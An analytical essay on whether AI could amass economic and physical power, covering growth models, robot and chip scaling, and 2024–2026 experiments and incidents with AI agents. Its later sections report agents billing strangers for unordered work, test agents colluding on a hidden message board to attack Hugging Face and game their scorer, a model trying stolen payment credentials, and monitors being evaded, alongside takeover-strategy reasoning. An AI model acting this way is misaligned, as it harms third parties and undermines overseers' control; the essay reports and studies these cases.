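Economists have a way to express the idea that thinking is not enough. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into two parts. The physical part, *P*, includes machines, buildings and people's hands. The intelligence part, *I*, is everything that people or computers can do remotely. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu an economist, and their model combines the two parts with a standard formula. In a simple case, where both parts have equal weight, output is

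*Y* = 1 / (½/*I* + ½/*P*).

If *I* and *P* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, and multiplying intelligence by ten raises output to 1.82. Even unlimited intelligence only removes the first term in the brackets, which raises output to 2. Physical capacity is then a bottleneck, meaning that output can't rise further unless *P* grows, however much of the other inputs is added.

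The height of the ceiling depends on how easily intelligence and physical capacity can replace each other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The simple formula has an elasticity of 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which would raise the ceiling from 2 to about 2.8 if the weights stayed equal. With an elasticity above 1, there would be no ceiling. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between intelligence and physical capacity, so Kording and Marinescu took 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. The model therefore shows how a ceiling could arise but doesn't establish its height.

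They expect *P* to grow much more slowly than *I*. The price of using AI for a given task was halving about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, halving roughly every 13 years. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares the economy to a baseball player whose muscles limit what he can do, however clever he becomes. A reader of that post replied that if a lack of intelligence is the main limit on robots, smarter AI should speed up robotics too.

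In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. They couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. But people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Simple machines can therefore do skilled work when something competent controls them. An AI that could control them would increase *P* as well as *I*, first by getting more out of existing machines and then by making new ones worth building. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

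### How fast could machines build more machines?

A short payback time gives investors a reason to buy robots, but the robots can't multiply faster than the industries that supply them. Binder therefore estimated how fast those industries could grow, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings they use. Binder applied John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which a set of industries can expand if they reinvest their output. Assuming that AGI-controlled machines do all the work and that there is no new science, Binder found that physical output could double roughly every year.

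Even with construction delays, the automated economy would double in well under two years. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, since they are a small part of the total. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and Binder argues that building more factories would be pointless without workers to run them.

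Reaching that rate would take time. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, partly because machine tools are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Minerals would not stop growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest very much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to every two years.

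In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman thought growth could become faster still. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, he noted, so physics allows very fast copying. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to double, and that an economy making computer chips is very complicated. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought much of it came from the difficulty of finding food and, in humans, from years of learning, whereas a factory can buy its energy and a new robot can copy a trained mind.

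Energy is a more direct test, because a solar panel has to produce the energy that goes into the next one. Shulman said that the best panels in sunny places already do this in about two-thirds of a year. Building the panel factories also takes energy, and a fast-growing industry can't spread that energy over ten years of production. He still expected better technology to bring the doubling time down to about a month. The Earth's total supply of sunlight is a distant limit. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the top of the atmosphere, and people use about 10¹³. Capturing 5 percent would provide a thousand times current use, or ten more doublings.

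Chip production is harder to speed up. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If its customers had to pay for all of it in one year, prices might rise to nearly two and a half times their previous level. Shulman thought buyers would accept this, given how much an AI worker running on each chip could earn.

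Wiblin pointed out that a chip plant takes years to build. Shulman replied that TSMC and its supplier ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, expand cautiously because they fear a fall in demand and can't train skilled staff quickly. He said that unlimited AI engineers would solve the staffing problem, that enormous profits would reduce the fear, and that many companies had grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years. Growth at that rate doubles a company's size every 1.7 to 2.6 years, so his examples show that complex industries can grow quickly, but much more slowly than doubling every month.

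Forethought, a research group, called this process an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay of that name and divided it into three stages. First, AIs direct human workers. Then robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year at first. In the last stage, nanotechnology might double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, follows the same order and considers the case for weekly doublings. That case depends on nanotechnology, the stage with the weakest evidence. Yearly doublings require only the kinds of machines that already exist and AI good enough to run them.

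### Why economists disagree with Epoch AI's researchers

According to Shulman, most economists think "explosive growth", meaning growth of at least 30 percent a year, is very unlikely. At that rate the economy would double about every two years and eight months. Shulman relied on a review of the usual objections by two researchers at the research group Epoch AI. They put numbers into the arguments and found it difficult to choose plausible values that ruled out explosive growth.

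Standard models seem to support Epoch's side. In most of them, investors can add machines but not workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. If money can also buy workers, in the form of robots and chips, this limit disappears and growth can fund more growth. Economists often respond with the Baumol effect. As farming became more productive, food became cheap and people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in farming did less for the economy as a whole. Whatever AI makes cheap may likewise shrink as a share of spending, until growth depends on the work AI can't do.

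The two sides disagree about whether there would be important work that AI couldn't do, and about how much it would matter if there were. Shulman said that several economists he had talked to were quietly assuming that AI would fail at management or at controlling robots, and that some changed their minds when they took the premise seriously. Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before workers run short, because the people who used to do the other nineteen can switch to that one. This assumes that they can all learn to do it. Shulman also said that the Industrial Revolution had its own Baumol effects and still left people far richer.

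The economists' argument is stronger for total income than for power. Paying human singers and babysitters can hold down measured growth without limiting how many chips or drones a factory can make. The ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model is a more serious problem for an AI trying to build things, but it lasts only as long as physical capacity can't grow.

### Seventeen doublings

All these growth rates describe a whole economy, and an AI acting on its own would start with very little of it. If it ran an industry with a hundred-thousandth of world output, or about $1 billion a year, that industry would have to double about 17 times to match everyone else, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. It would have to double about 13 times to reach a tenth of the world's output. The time this takes also depends on how fast the rest of the world grows.

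| AI's industry doubles every | The rest of the world doubles every | Time until they match |
|---|---|---|
| year | (no growth) | 17 years |
| year | 25 years | 18 years |
| year | two years | 34 years |
| month | (no growth) | 17 months |
| month | year | 18.5 months |

If everyone else has the same technology and doubles at the same speed, the AI's industry never catches up, which is a numerical version of Hanson's objection. The AI's industry would also struggle to double every year on its own. Binder calculated that rate for 402 industries that supply one another, and a billion-dollar business can't own a small copy of each. It would have to buy its chips, steel and machine tools from companies that could raise their prices, sell to someone else, or ask what the machines are for.

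Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Production of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, and that of industrial arms only every eight years. In the most comparable past cases, such as the Second World War and the demand for drones in Ukraine, a sudden need made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. A similar shock might cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to five to eight months. Epoch AI assumes that humans run the factories, so AGI might expand production faster.

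Computing power can grow faster than the factories that supply it, because the chips also improve. Even so, if the computing power of newly made AI chips doubled every nine months, 17 doublings would take nearly 13 years.

AI companies can also get more chips by outbidding other buyers. TSMC said in 2023 that AI chips brought in 6 percent of its revenue, according to Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours. That share could double only four times, to 96 percent. After that, buyers who wanted more chips would have to wait for new plants.

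Electricity supply would grow even more slowly. Binder expects generation to take four years to double and another two to double again. Shulman granted that rich countries often restrict the building of power plants, but he thought some country would allow fast construction if the profits were large enough, as the United Arab Emirates did with Dubai. An AI might find such a country, but its government would know about the power stations and could switch them off.

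A large country would need far fewer doublings. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could match the rest of the world in fewer than two doublings if other countries didn't grow. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. An AI that took control of such a country's industry would start from that position, while one that had built its own billion-dollar business would still be about 15 doublings behind.

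## 2024 to 2026: AI agents are given money and compute

An AI that set out to build a billion-dollar business would first have to make a small one pay. Since 2024, several people and companies have given real money to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts and other tools. Some simple arithmetic helps in judging the results. Suppose each dollar an agent spends brings back *R* dollars, and the agent reinvests everything. After *n* rounds, a starting budget *B* has become

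*B* · *R*ⁿ.

The budget grows only if *R* stays above 1 when the agent's spending includes the compute it runs on. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, each rented server earned twice its rent, so *R* was 2. An agent with $300 would need 20 doublings to reach about $300 million, enough to buy roughly 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each.

| Money back per dollar spent | Rounds from $300 to $300 million | Time at one round a week |
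|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | never | never |
| $1.05 | 284 | 5.4 years |
| $1.10 | 145 | 2.8 years |
| $1.50 | 35 | 8 months |
| $2.00 | 20 | under 5 months |

*R* would probably fall along the way, because a service that only a hundred people want can't absorb a million dollars. Who supplied the money and who holds the account also matter. If somebody else owns the account, they can cut the agent off from everything it has earned by changing the password.

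### Truth Terminal's gifts

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI millionaire, got its money almost entirely from gifts. It is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, built on Meta's Llama model. It began posting on the social network X in June 2024. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that it told the investor Marc Andreessen it needed funds for hardware, technical support and "a chance to escape into the wild". Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

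That October, an anonymous account created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, based on one of the bot's recurring themes, and the bot endorsed it. Speculators then sent the bot large amounts of GOAT and other tokens, as they often do with public figures whose praise might raise a token's price. The total value of GOAT passed $1 billion. The bot's holdings peaked in 2025 at $50 million or $66 million (Walker gives both figures).

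Truth Terminal went from $50,000 to $50 million, about ten doublings, in about a year at most. But the $50,000 didn't earn the rest. Strangers gave it tokens, and speculation set their price, so there is no *R* to calculate. By October 2025, GOAT had lost over 90 percent of its peak value. Some of the appeal was novelty. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that the price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a person was writing the posts.

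A person controlled the money. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, points out that the bot could act only through Ayrey, so there was no point in trying to trick it into sending its funds to someone else. Ayrey also had to approve its posts. Before approving the endorsement of GOAT, he asked the model several times whether it meant what it had written. Truth Terminal therefore shows that people will give a great deal of money to an AI, at least when a person supervises it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, expects others to use such bots to persuade people to send money to the bots' owners.

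### Trying to earn a profit

A shop is a better test, because customers pay for something they want. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*, the shop started with $1,000 and had under $800 a month later. Claude had stocked up on tungsten cubes after an employee jokingly asked for one, then sold them at a loss.

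Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. Newer models ran it with better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making the AI check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. A second AI, added as chief executive to impose discipline, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

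Those profitable weeks are the best evidence so far of an agent getting back more than it spent. However, most of the customers worked for Anthropic, and people approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and rescued the AI from bad deals. In one case, an employee had to explain that an onion contract the AI was about to make would break a 1958 US law. A shop that had to pay for all this help might not have made a profit.

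Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs experiments with AI agents, gave its agents much less help. In its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got $350, a computer and an existing phone app to promote for 24 hours. It gained five users and no new revenue. It spent $99.50 on hired testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app. Many of its problems were about access. Websites blocked it as a bot, its logins to advertising services failed, and the system that issued its payment card was broken.

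Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models. Each had 72 hours to make as much money as it could, starting with $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 real visitors and earned nothing. After its email providers blocked further messages, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unrequested invoices. Bottleneck Labs voided all of these invoices before the agents could collect any money.

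The seven agents spent about $360 from their accounts, while the compute to run them cost about $2,800, or $400 each on average. If an average agent had paid for its own compute, it would have used up its $300 in a little over two days without buying anything else. Almost all of the agents chose to sit idle most of the time, so busier ones would have run out sooner.

Stronger models have since done better but still lost money. In late November 2026, for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The rules barred them from contacting strangers to sell things, which ruled out the spam of the earlier tests. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the businesses took in $825.91 from 12 sales and lost $2,742. They earned back about 23 cents per dollar spent, not counting the cost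 of compute.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little. It made no sales and turned away paying customers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and earned back about 41 cents per dollar spent. Its most efficient business, which prepared energy-code reports for builders, took in $316 and lost $134, earning back 70 cents per dollar spent.

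Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, with the same spending and the same average sale, it would have earned back about 96 cents of each dollar it spent. It would still have lost money, and compute would add to the loss, but a modest improvement in selling could raise *R* above 1 for some small businesses. The sample is tiny, and few businesses run by people make a profit in their first three days.

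Agents have done much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run an imaginary vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Much of the difference seems to come from having to find customers in the real world.

An agent could sell its labor instead of starting a company. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a model can be worth the cost of its compute without being as good as an employee, and many companies already pay to use AI models. That money goes to the developers, so even very profitable AI work leaves the AI with nothing to reinvest.

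### Agents that entered other people's systems

An agent that steals money or compute doesn't need customers. In 2026 agents broke into outside systems, but investigators found that they were trying to complete tests rather than make money.

The largest case began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and gave each a limited budget. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigated the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and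 they were trying to learn how to fool the program that would score them.

Karnofsky had assumed in his argument about hundreds of millions of copies that the copies would work together. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although OpenAI had not told them to. They divided up the work and passed projects to agents with more budget left. Some agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may partly explain their cooperation. The incident shows that copies can cooperate on a large scale, but their common aim was to pass a test, and permanently taking over a company's computers would be a much bigger undertaking.

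The agents used outside computing power, including someone else's cloud machine, but they depended on the compute OpenAI had assigned to them. On July 12 many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One agent mistook its loss of access for a temporary fault and waited for the service to recover. According to OpenAI, the agents continued to intrude into OpenAI's own infrastructure after that.

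In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service.

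This is the clearest attempt to get money in any of these incidents, though the agent needed only enough to pay for a phone number. It shows why people worry about AIs acquiring resources even when nobody has given them a desire for wealth, since money is useful for many other tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by them to hide what they had done. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

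In these incidents, the agents got into other people's systems, but their models stayed on machines that the developers could switch off. None was a full escape, in which an AI runs on computers outside its developer's control and can keep itself running there. To do that, an AI would also have to move its own model, find enough suitable chips to run it, and keep using those chips after their owners noticed the charges.

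When a criminal uses an agent to hijack computers, the criminal chooses the targets and keeps the proceeds, so the agent gains no resources of its own. But an agent would need much the same skills to acquire resources for itself. One that can get into a company's servers to improve a test score could use the same ability to get compute, if it had a reason to and could avoid being cut off.

### Compute on loan

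While agents were failing to earn a few hundred dollars, their developers were giving them resources worth far more. Wijk and colleagues analyzed the Hugging Face attack with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI in six days. That is nearly 500 times what Andon Labs' 15 businesses took in.

Research laboratories also give models a growing share of their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents was doubling about every five and a half months. It expects this growth to slow,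 and the time needed to build chip plants will eventually limit it.

*People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) reports that some private investors now let AI agents run their portfolios.

These developments make the scenarios of 2008 look somewhat dated. An AI whose developer keeps buying it more chips doesn't need to take over other people's computers, as Yudkowsky's AGI did, or hide its growth. It doesn't need an *R* above 1 either, because the developer's customers and investors pay. If such an AI had its own aims, stealing a few servers would risk its access to a much larger supply. The more compute its developer gives it, the stronger Shulman's point becomes that AIs planning a takeover might do better to wait.

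However, a model that leads a research project does not control the compute it uses, because people set its budget and purpose and can change both. Anthropic's 26 percent figure measures who led the work, not how much of the company's compute Claude could use as it liked. To use the machines for something else, Claude would have to evade its supervisors and their monitoring software. Even the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face lost most of their strength when their runs ended.

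Developers can take resources back from an AI only if they know it is misusing them, and in 2026 they were sometimes slow to find out. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system its agents had been using to send unauthorized messages, but by July 8 agents had found a way to communicate through the new one.

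Better monitoring would help. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch and block the kind of behavior seen in its incidents. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the exercise as a simulation.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

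Developers must also be willing to take the compute back. If AI leads a quarter of a company's research, switching it off stops that research, while a rival may continue its own. Software and training methods written by AI agents would also remain in use after the agents were stopped. If one model had biased the training of its successor, taking away the first model's compute would not undo the bias. Anthropic's assessment found no such bias, but the incidents it covered were short hacking exercises, which would be unlikely to reveal it.

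An AI could also come to own the money it has been lent. Ayrey has set up a non-profit to own Truth Terminal's wallets until the law allows AIs to own things themselves. Lazar asked in 2024 whether an agent that supported itself for years with its own resources should be a separate legal entity. If a country recognized such an agent as one, the agent could keep and reinvest its earnings, and its makers might need a court's permission to take them away.
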